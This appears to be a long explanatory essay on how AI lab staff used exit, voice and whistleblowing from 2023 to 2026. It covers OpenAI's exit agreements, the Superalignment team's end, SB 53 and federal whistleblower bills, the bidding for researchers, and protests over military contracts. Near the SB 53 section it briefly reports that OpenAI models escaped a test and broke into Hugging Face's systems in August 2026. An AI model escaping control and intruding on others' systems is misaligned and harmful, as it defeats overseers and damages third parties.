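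The staff's letter accused the board of undermining the mission, and they did not set out to weaken oversight of AI safety. But employees with valuable shares have a financial interest in the company's growth, which is threatened if the board slows it down. Because their skills are scarce, researchers could resist a reckless chief executive, but they can also protect one from the board.

Much of the staff's leverage depended on allies who also wanted Altman back. If the employees had opposed him, the outcome might have been different. Microsoft would have had little reason to offer them jobs, and the share sale would have given them a reason to keep quiet.

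### Did the staff save OpenAI?

Those who defended the letter thought the staff had rescued the company from an incompetent board. Murati testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She stood by her criticisms of Altman, but said they concerned the chaos he created and had nothing to do with safety, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. If the trouble was mainly bad management, destroying the company was far out of proportion to the problem.

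Sutskever came to a similar conclusion, although he had written the case against Altman. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but he was sure that this was not one of them. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), he told the court that he had voted to reinstate Altman because the instability might ruin the company, and called it "a Hail Mary". He is not a neutral witness, because he still has a financial interest in OpenAI and believes that it is probably paying his legal fees. But he said much the same when he signed the letter, even though signing it hurt his pride.

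But the danger this defence relies on came largely from the staff themselves. Their threat to leave put OpenAI at risk of falling apart, and many of them signed because of that risk. If they had been willing to work under Shear while he investigated the dismissal, as he promised to do, the company would probably have survived.

But no single employee could choose that outcome. By Monday, an engineer who refused to sign would have changed only her standing with her colleagues, and she could reasonably believe that Altman's return was the only way to keep the company together. Campbell made that judgement partly for the sake of safety research. A little more than a year after the letter, OpenAI had dissolved her team and she had left.

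## OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024: the price of leaving and speaking

In the months after almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign, a smaller number did so individually. Many of them had worked on safety, and several gave no reason. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned.

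### What a leaver had to sign

The shares in the earlier examples were unvested, meaning the employee had not yet earned them, and anyone who resigns expects to lose unvested shares. OpenAI's agreements also put at risk vested equity, which was pay for work already done. The process had four steps.

1. On joining, employees accepted terms under which they would forfeit even their vested equity unless they signed a "general release" when they left. A general release is normally a promise not to sue, so a new recruit had little reason to expect anything more.
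2. On leaving, they received a letter giving them 60 days to sign. Some had only a week, according to Gizmodo.
3. The document contained a non-disparagement clause, a contract term forbidding a current or former employee to criticise the company. It lasted for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, as Vox's Kelsey Piper wrote in a passage quoted by Willison.
4. People who signed could still lose their vested equity if they later broke the terms. OpenAI could also exclude them from the occasional sales to investors. The company's equity did not trade on any exchange, so these sales were the main way to turn it into cash.

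A court might not have enforced all of these terms, because a contract normally requires each side to give something and OpenAI was offering people only what they already owned. But few people with a week to decide and most of their savings at stake would want to test that.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, was the first person known to have refused to sign its exit agreement. He resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, AI that could do roughly anything a person can. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. He thought it was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

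Giving up the money left him free to criticise OpenAI but not to reveal its secrets, because he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining. At first he was unsure whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

Of the four options that Brian Barry distinguished, the agreement penalised only leaving noisily. A researcher who wanted to work elsewhere could sign, say nothing and keep everything she had earned. Leaving became more expensive only for people like Kokotajlo, who wanted to be able to explain themselves afterwards. Even they might not have known how much they stood to lose until they had decided to go.

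### Altman's apology and the release of former staff

Vox published its first report on Friday 17 May. The next day Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision, as Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*.

Vox then obtained company documents that made this harder to believe. Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had reportedly signed some of the documents that contained the threat to equity. According to Gizmodo, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Executives sign many papers without reading every clause, so the signatures do not prove that Altman lied.

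OpenAI never took anyone's equity, but this is also a weak defence, because a company does not have to carry out a threat if everyone gives in to it.

By Thursday 23 May OpenAI was releasing most former employees from the clause. It told them it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and promised to remove the clause from its standard paperwork. Kokotajlo, who had been prepared to lose his equity, could therefore keep it.

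Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI and so could not threaten to quit, but the company gave way to him within a week. His leverage came from making the terms public. Everyone at OpenAI who held equity would leave one day, so the terms threatened even people with no particular interest in safety. They could also have deterred recruits. Dropping the terms cost OpenAI little money but exposed it to more criticism.

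### The end of the Superalignment team

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced their departures three days before Vox's report. They led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had created in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be used over four years.

Leike said publicly that OpenAI had become increasingly hostile to safety work and had deprived his team of resources, including the promised computing power, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024). In reply, Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after creating it, and moved its remaining members to other groups.

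OpenAI's promise to the team had been vague. The company's computing power was growing quickly, so a fifth of what it had in mid-2023 would soon be a much smaller share of the total. OpenAI also had not said how much the team would get each year, so it could provide little at first and say the rest was coming, but it could hardly say that after disbanding the team.

Another member of the team, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had tried voice first. By his account, he wrote a memo criticising OpenAI's security and shared it with the board after a serious security incident. OpenAI reprimanded him for this and later dismissed him, saying he had leaked information. He had also declined to sign the staff's letter in November 2023. His account is one-sided, but if it is accurate, even objecting privately to the board could be risky.

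In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He was a critic who had left in April, so his figure is probably approximate.

These exits seem to have changed little about how OpenAI treated safety research. The board set up a safety committee at the end of May, but Altman was initially one of its members. The company did not revive the Superalignment team, and later that year it also dissolved the team Rosie Campbell worked on. After the founders of Anthropic left, OpenAI had rebuilt its safety staff with new recruits, but in 2024 it closed the team that similar recruits would most naturally have joined.

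OpenAI quickly changed its exit agreements but not its allocation of computing power, perhaps because changing the agreements required it to give up almost nothing, while any processor given to safety research was unavailable to the teams building products. Leike had also already resigned, so OpenAI could no longer keep him by giving his team what he wanted. He soon joined Anthropic.

### What outsiders could not learn

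People learn much more from an exit when the person leaving explains it, and the agreements prevented that explanation. OpenAI's managers could still ask people why they were leaving, but the public and the remaining staff could not expect a frank answer. William Saunders, who had worked on Superalignment, resigned in February 2024. When somebody asked him why, he answered "no comment".

An invented example shows how this can mislead people. Suppose ten researchers resign, five of them with serious concerns about safety. If all ten are free to talk, perhaps four of the five will speak up. Only one of the six who stay silent is worried, so an outsider can reasonably treat silence as a good sign.

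Now suppose that all ten, including the five who are worried, sign a secret promise not to criticise the company, and all ten stay silent. An outsider who does not know about the promise will still assume that about one in six of the silent leavers is worried, when the true figure is one in two. If the promise becomes known, outsiders will no longer be misled, but they will also learn nothing from silence, so a researcher who left happily cannot prove it by staying silent.

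The agreements also weakened voice inside the company. A threat to resign in protest gets part of its force from what the employee might say afterwards. If managers expect a researcher to sign such an agreement, they only have to consider the cost of replacing her, not the bad publicity. The agreements could also leave remaining staff guessing why their colleagues had left.

### The "right to warn" letter

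On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account while governments did not effectively oversee them. They asked the companies to accept four principles:

1. not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity
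2. to provide an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
3. to let staff raise concerns publicly, provided that they protect trade secrets
4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

The fourth principle went furthest, but the signatories accepted that people should first use an adequate anonymous process, if one existed, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

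Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had links to Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Thirteen signatures were far fewer than the 747 of the previous November, but nobody stood to make money from this letter.

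The accusations that accompanied the letter were mostly general. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first, as quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. His one specific complaint in the *New York Times* was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Sherwood News pointed out that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed so thin. That is plausible, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a warning is weak or whether it is serious but can't be shared in full.

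### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the company had required staff to give up their right to federal whistleblower rewards and to get its consent before giving information to the authorities. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

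The complaint relied on SEC rules, adopted after the 2008 financial crisis, that forbid companies from stopping people from reporting possible violations of securities law. The rules give little help to an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous but has no reason to think anyone has misled investors. SEC investigations are normally confidential, so it is hard to know what became of the complaint.

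### California's SB 53

The "right to warn" signatories had complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they feared were legal. California partly addressed this in September 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which applies to companies that train AI models with very large amounts of computing power.

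All employees of these companies can now report violations of the act, such as a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risks. "Covered employees", whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a catastrophic danger even when no law has been broken. Companies may not use contracts to prevent these reports or retaliate against the people who make them (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107.1*, 2025). The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform their directors every quarter.

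The section also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must provide "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

Its weaknesses are mostly in the definitions. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of these:

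- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model escaping human control

A researcher who expects 49 deaths is not protected under this definition, and neither is one who thinks that criminals will use a model to direct a huge cyberattack themselves. The institute also notes that it is unclear who is a covered employee. (Cullen O'Keefe, one of those who left OpenAI in 2024, went to the institute as its director of research.)

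Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Her concerns do not resemble any of the three kinds of incident, so SB 53, including its rule on evidence, would probably not have helped her unless she had reported a violation of the law.

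The act also leaves out contractors, who do a lot of safety testing. A California State Assembly analysis lists their removal among the amendments to the bill. Winshell (2025) criticises late changes that narrowed who qualifies for protection, in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, although the employee can also sue for damages.

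The reports that SB 53 protects go to managers, certain colleagues, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. The law therefore does not protect the freedom to criticise a former employer in public, which Kokotajlo risked his equity to keep. A company could still ask a departing employee to promise not to criticise it publicly, as long as the contract allowed the protected reports.

California's SB 53 was in force in late 2026, but the state was still deciding how to implement parts of it, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI had opposed the act. In August 2026, after its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the act (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

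An employee who had foreseen that escape could have cited a cyberattack without human oversight. But to be protected for warning of a catastrophic risk, she would also have needed reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

### Federal bills

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, has a much lower threshold. Sayidali and colleagues explain that it would protect people who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. Federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades. The bill would also stop companies from forcing retaliation disputes into private arbitration.

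The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover former employees as well as current ones. Chuck Grassley's office says in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage both groups from approaching the federal government. Like SB 53, the bill is aimed at reports to the authorities and within companies, and would not give people a general right to criticise a former employer.

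Twenty-two groups wrote in support of the bill, but Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no action since the Senate sent it to a committee on the day it was introduced. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Their amendment also covered contractors.

The House passed its version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate did not debate its own version on the floor, where senators could have voted on the amendment. POGO (2026), a group that monitors government, explained in September that negotiators might work from the Senate committee's text instead. The negotiators were still reconciling the two versions in early October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent them its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization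 Act* (2026).

A third proposal, the Great American AI Act, might remove some state protections while adding federal ones. Its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft in June 2026. It would turn the leading state rules against retaliation into national standards, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office. But it would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), so employees could end up depending on whatever protections Congress kept in the final text.

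Many observers thought the draft was unlikely to pass the House, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. In July, the draft's sponsors introduced the part on independent audits and transparency reports as a separate bill.

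## The bidding for AI researchers, 2025–2026

By 2025, a small number of AI researchers could leave for a better-paid job the same week, so legal protection mattered less to them. Hirschman's reasoning suggests that these job offers should have made their complaints more effective but less frequent. Over the next two years these researchers changed employers often and became very rich, but few visibly influenced a company's policy.

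### What Meta offered

In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced a "superintelligence" laboratory under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. By the end of the month Meta had recruited about 20 senior researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to TBPN Digest (2025).

The best-known figure came from Sam Altman, who said on his brother's podcast that Meta was offering many of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted (Quartz, *Sam Altman says Meta is dangling $100 million signing bonuses*). Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was "being dishonest" (Shibu 2025, *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*). Bosworth did not deny the sum itself, but said that some recruits had received offers of $100 million in total compensation,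 for a small number of leadership roles (*Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*). Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who moved together from OpenAI to Meta, denied getting a $100 million signing bonus.

Press reports gave larger sums, mostly from unnamed sources. Bloomberg reported a package of $200 million over several years for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on foundation models. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, could have earned $1.5 billion over six years if every bonus and share had paid out in full. Meta called that figure "inaccurate and ridiculous", and nobody has disclosed what Tulloch eventually accepted (The Next Web's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*).

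The pay companies have confirmed is much lower, but it covers only base salaries, which American employers must declare when they sponsor foreign staff for visas. The highest salaries declared in 2025 were $530,000 at OpenAI and $690,000 at Anthropic (Nguyen, *What top US tech firms pay their employees*, 2025). A year later Anthropic declared two salaries above $1 million, the higher being $1.38 million (Shopifreaks, *Anthropic is quietly minting millionaires*, 2026). Fortune (2025) gives a range of $305,000 to $581,000 for research scientists at Meta, and adds that shares and bonuses can double or triple the total. Even tripled, the top of that range is under $2 million, so the huge packages are a poor guide to what most researchers earned.

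### How the other companies responded

OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff it felt as if someone had "broken into our home and stolen something" (Fortune, 2025). He promised to recalibrate pay, and Bosworth said that Altman was making counter-offers. Fortune (2025) described other employers holding on to researchers with very high pay and strict non-compete clauses, which restrict work for a competitor.

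Google and Meta also sped up vesting, so some researchers could cash in large share grants within months, according to Fortune (2026). Faster vesting makes an offer more attractive, but it should also make researchers harder to keep. A recruit whose shares vest over four years forfeits most of them by leaving after one year, but forfeits very little once the shares have vested.

Meta lost some of its recruits quickly. In August 2025 it confirmed that Ethan Knight had left its central research team, TBD Lab, after less than a month. Two other people the press had counted as departures had never started there (The Verge's *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*). Tulloch left in September 2026, less than a year after joining, reportedly for Anthropic. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* mentions several other prized recruits who soon left, some for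 OpenAI. These cases do not show what share of Meta's recruits stayed, and some of the other departures in the news were from its wider AI division, which employs thousands of people.

### Thinking Machines and Lilian Weng

Start-ups had even more trouble keeping people. Mira Murati, who founded Thinking Machines after leaving OpenAI, refused Zuckerberg's offer to buy it. He then approached more than a dozen of her employees, according to Reuters. Tulloch turned him down at first but joined Meta months later. Others went to OpenAI in January 2026, and Meta hired five more founding members that spring. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the staff told Fortune that money was the main reason for the departures. Shares in a young company are riskier pay than shares in Google or in a laboratory about to go public.

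Lilian Weng, another co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, left in late July 2026. She wrote that she had been ill more often in the past seven months than ever before, and that the stress and workload were more than her health could bear. Within days, OpenAI confirmed that she was rejoining the company to work on using AI to build better AI (Constantin, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*, 2026). After her departure, two of the six co-founders remained and 13 of the 42 founding staff had left, according to Huxiu's *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026).

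Weng was giving up the duties of a co-founder when she resigned, and Huxiu adds that she had no dispute with OpenAI when she first left it in 2024. Anyone testing Hirschman's theory by counting resignations would have to leave hers out, although her prominence and her safety work at OpenAI could make it look like a protest.

### Which companies kept their researchers

The best recent figures by company come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs. According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for every one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in spring 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

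These ratios exaggerate the differences in retention, because a fast-growing company hires many people whether or not its existing staff are content. Zeki also estimates that research and engineering headcount has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. If both companies grew at those rates in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7% of its starting headcount that year and OpenAI about 21%. That is a threefold difference, compared with a nearly fourfold difference in the ratios. Many of Anthropic's staff are also so new that they have had little time to become unhappy.

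Researchers who left DeepMind mostly stayed in the industry. Of those who left in the year before August 2026, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI.

### Did anyone get a change in policy?

DeepMind's researchers had both a grievance and plenty of job offers. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had tightened its internal review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive work. Researchers who had joined an institution famous for publishing now found it harder to publish, and many were asked to work on Google's products. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said departures increased at about the same time. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had 29 authors, 13 of whom have since left.

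Nolan does not report that DeepMind relaxed the rules to keep anyone. As with the Nigerian railway, the people who cared most about open research seem to have left instead of fighting for it. But the staff Nolan interviewed also mentioned cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to list, so the rules may have been a minor cause of the departures. Some DeepMind staff were campaigning for a union in 2026, so easy exit did not silence everyone there.

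Noam Shazeer came closer to getting the policy he wanted. He helped build LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, and left in frustration in 2021 because the company was slow to turn it into a product. In 2024 Google brought him back through a deal that reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license his start-up's technology, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*. By then Google was releasing chatbots, but it was responding to OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT, and Shazeer's threat to leave had achieved nothing in 2021. He left again in June 2026, for OpenAI. Researchers can use their leverage to speed a company up, as Shazeer tried to do when he complained that Google was too cautious.

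Other researchers gained influence over their own work. Weng got a more focused job. Shengjia Zhao moved from OpenAI to Meta in June 2025, and a month later Meta made him chief scientist of the new laboratory (Wagner 2025, *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*). A chief scientist may well redirect a laboratory's computing power, but giving Zhao a position from which to argue for changes is different from agreeing to a particular change to keep him.

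Some employees may have won concessions that nobody outside the company has heard of. In the longer version of the exit, voice and loyalty game, a company that needs an employee avoids decisions that employee would object to. A researcher could also have won more processors for a safety project in a short conversation that neither side had a reason to publicise. The public record is therefore weak evidence about small concessions, but better evidence about company-wide rules, which are hard to change without anyone noticing.

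*Researchers United?*, a Brookings article by a venture capitalist, argues that AI researchers may be the most powerful workforce in modern history but have barely used that power collectively. The bidding of 2025 and 2026 is better evidence of the lack of collective action than of the power, since researchers mostly bargained individually. The article also acknowledges that company leaders control the budgets and that others will replace researchers who resign.

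### Why money is the easier concession

A company can give one person a raise in private, while a policy applies to everyone. Computing power is between the two, because a company can give extra processors to one researcher's team, but other teams then have fewer and will probably notice. An exception to the publication rules is even harder to keep quiet, because it results in a published paper.

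But raises for a few researchers can become much more expensive if their colleagues find out. Suppose a company gives 20 researchers an extra $10 million each. This costs $200 million, which a large AI company can easily afford. If 1,000 colleagues then demand the same, matching those raises would add $10 billion. OpenAI faced a similar problem on a smaller scale when Chen had to promise a general review of pay after Meta's offers became widely known. At Meta, Bosworth insisted that the largest sums were for a few leaders, presumably to prevent the same demand there.

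Besides money, researchers care about access to computing power, influence over what a company builds and the freedom to choose a technical approach, according to Axios. They can often get these by moving to a company that already offers them, which is much easier than persuading their current employer to change. Some also expect their bargaining power to decline as AI takes over more of their work, which gives them a reason to take the money now.

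### What a refusal shows about loyalty

When a researcher turns down an enormous offer, it is natural to credit her loyalty. In terms of the condition for a credible threat, a refusal shows only that:

exit cost + loyalty ≥ gain in pay + moral cost of staying

She might have little loyalty and a very high exit cost, or she might simply dislike the company making the offer.

Unvested shares make it hard to tell whether a researcher who refuses a rival's offer is acting from loyalty or self-interest. Suppose she holds $20 million in unvested shares, which she would lose by leaving, and the rival offers her $50 million more than her present pay. If the shares keep their value, refusing costs her $30 million, so she must care a great deal about her employer or its mission. If she expects the shares to triple, leaving would mean giving up $60 million to gain $50 million, so refusing is in her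 financial interest.

Anthropic's staff had good reason for such hopes. By June 2026 investors valued the company at $965 billion, far more than at the start of the year (Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*). In October investors expected it to seek a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion when it listed, down from the $2 trillion they had projected in August (The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026)). Its low turnover could reflect belief in its mission, the rising value of its shares, or both.

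Anthropic's leaders also seem to struggle to tell these motives apart. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that new recruits come for the money, although his company pays more than any other, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries*. Interviewers now reportedly ask candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate admitted that he would not be happy, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. The question probably identifies only candidates who answer honestly, since some applicants spend more than $4,000 on coaching for these interviews.

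A better test of loyalty will come when employees can sell their shares freely. Those who then stay despite higher offers elsewhere will have shown more loyalty than anyone could in 2025. Tulloch's case shows the risk of judging too early, since anyone counting refusals that summer would have considered him loyal.

### Leaving a laboratory but not the industry

A researcher who distrusts OpenAI's managers can escape them by joining Anthropic. But if she objects to how fast the whole industry is building more capable AI, the same move is hardly an exit, because her skills still contribute to that work. What she has learned about training advanced models may also help her new employer go faster.

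A researcher who moved to Anthropic would also not be joining a company that intends to slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as saying that any slowdown in development has to be industry-wide. He also says that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

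A researcher might still have good reasons to move. If she thinks someone will build very powerful AI whatever she does, she may want the most careful laboratory to get there first. She might also expect her new employer to listen to her more. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. This gives employees some formal power, but only when the founders agree with them, and they could use it either to strengthen or to weaken oversight.

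AI researchers have moved between firms too unevenly for their moves to cancel out and go unnoticed, a possibility that worried Hirschman. In June 2026 Shazeer and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on AlphaFold, announced within days of each other that they were leaving Google, and Kahn reports that the company's shares fell by more than 5% the following Monday. Google's managers could not have missed the departures, but they would have struggled to identify any one policy to change, because one man was going to OpenAI and the other to Anthropic, while colleagues elsewhere were leaving for money, science or their health.

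## Staff petitions against military contracts, 2024–2026

The researchers who gained most from the bidding for talent bargained individually, but some of their colleagues tried to act together. Between 2024 and 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed at least four letters against military work, none of which stopped a contract. Anthropic was the only leading AI company to refuse the Pentagon's terms in 2026, and it apparently did so without a petition from its staff.

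### Project Nimbus and the dismissals

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Opposition inside Google grew after the war in Gaza began. In April 2024 protesters held sit-ins at the company's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, until police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed about 50 people (Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* gives the same figure). The company said everyone dismissed had disrupted the workplace, while the organisers said some had only been bystanders.

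Google kept the contract. In 2018 it had given up Maven after about a dozen people resigned, but in April 2024 its managers dismissed about four times as many. If replacing each of them cost $1.5 million, an invented figure, the total would have been $75 million. Managers evidently thought Google could afford this, and the remaining staff learned as much from the dismissals. Employees were then less able to exploit uncertainty about how much the company needed them.

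A month later, about 200 employees of Google DeepMind, roughly 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. *Time* magazine reported in August that the signatories had received no meaningful answer.

DeepMind's staff had a particular reason to expect Google to refuse military work. According to Lovely, when the founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much. Google had promised that no military would use DeepMind's technology and that an independent ethics board would oversee any artificial general intelligence it built. The board met once. In 2017 the founders tried to break away, but they stayed after Google raised their pay and that of their staff. The dispute was about who controlled the technology, and raising pay presumably cost Google less than giving up control.

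### Google removes its pledge

In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance that it had published after the Maven protests. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, was one of the two executives who announced the new policy. When *Time* asked whether he had compromised to keep pursuing artificial general intelligence, he said no. He pointed to geopolitical uncertainty, said people could no longer take the victory of democratic values for granted, and concluded that companies like his needed to work with governments.

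In 2018, Google employees had won the end of one contract and a public promise about future ones. Google could withdraw the promise at any time, and it did so once staff had lost the leverage that produced it.

### The Pentagon's demand on Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its model, Claude, was the first from a leading AI company to be used on the government's classified networks. Some of that use was through Palantir's Maven Smart System.

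Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of its AI for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing a court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept, and that Amodei refused on the 26th.

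Amodei (2026) gave his reasons publicly the same day in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He argued that the law on surveillance had not caught up with the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anybody's life. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence, but said current AI was too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person involved.

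The Pentagon had threatened to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label previously reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. It had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

On 27 February President Trump announced that all federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and made it formal on 3 March.

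### The joint letter and OpenAI's agreement

While Anthropic was refusing, employees of its competitors circulated an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "put aside their differences" and reject the same two uses. By the evening of 26 February, more than 160 people from Google and 40 from OpenAI had signed, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The totals eventually reached nearly 1,000 from Google and over 100 from OpenAI. Separately, more than 100 of Google's AI staff asked Jeff Dean, now the company's chief scientist, for the same limits.

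Sam Altman had said that week that OpenAI shared Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons. He was already negotiating with the Pentagon, according to Hvylya, citing The Atlantic. He announced an agreement on 27 February, within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing.

OpenAI's contract allows the Pentagon to use its models "for all lawful purposes". *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons for signing: the military needs strong AI because its adversaries will have it, and OpenAI wanted to calm the dispute between the government and the AI companies. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer everyone the same terms, and it opposed the designation of Anthropic.

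OpenAI also said it had the same limits as Anthropic and better means of enforcing them. It said its models would run only in the cloud, not on the weapons, and its own engineers would be involved. But the contract bars using the models to direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI offered no proof that its limits would hold, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claim about surveillance "misleading at best".

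On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies, the gap Amodei had described. This is the closest the staff came to a success in 2026. They may have contributed to it, but journalists and outside critics were making the same complaint that weekend, and OpenAI credited its discussions with the Pentagon. OpenAI also gave up little by making the change, since the Pentagon agreed to it and OpenAI kept the contract.

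Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware work in OpenAI's robotics division, resigned on 7 March. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisution were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that she had not been a researcher or the head of all robotics. OpenAI also said it had no plans to replace her, according to TechBriefly (2026). Taken literally, this means it would spend almost nothing on replacing her. A company would want to give that impression whether or not it was true, but one departure seems unlikely to have outweighed the contract.

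### Google's agreement

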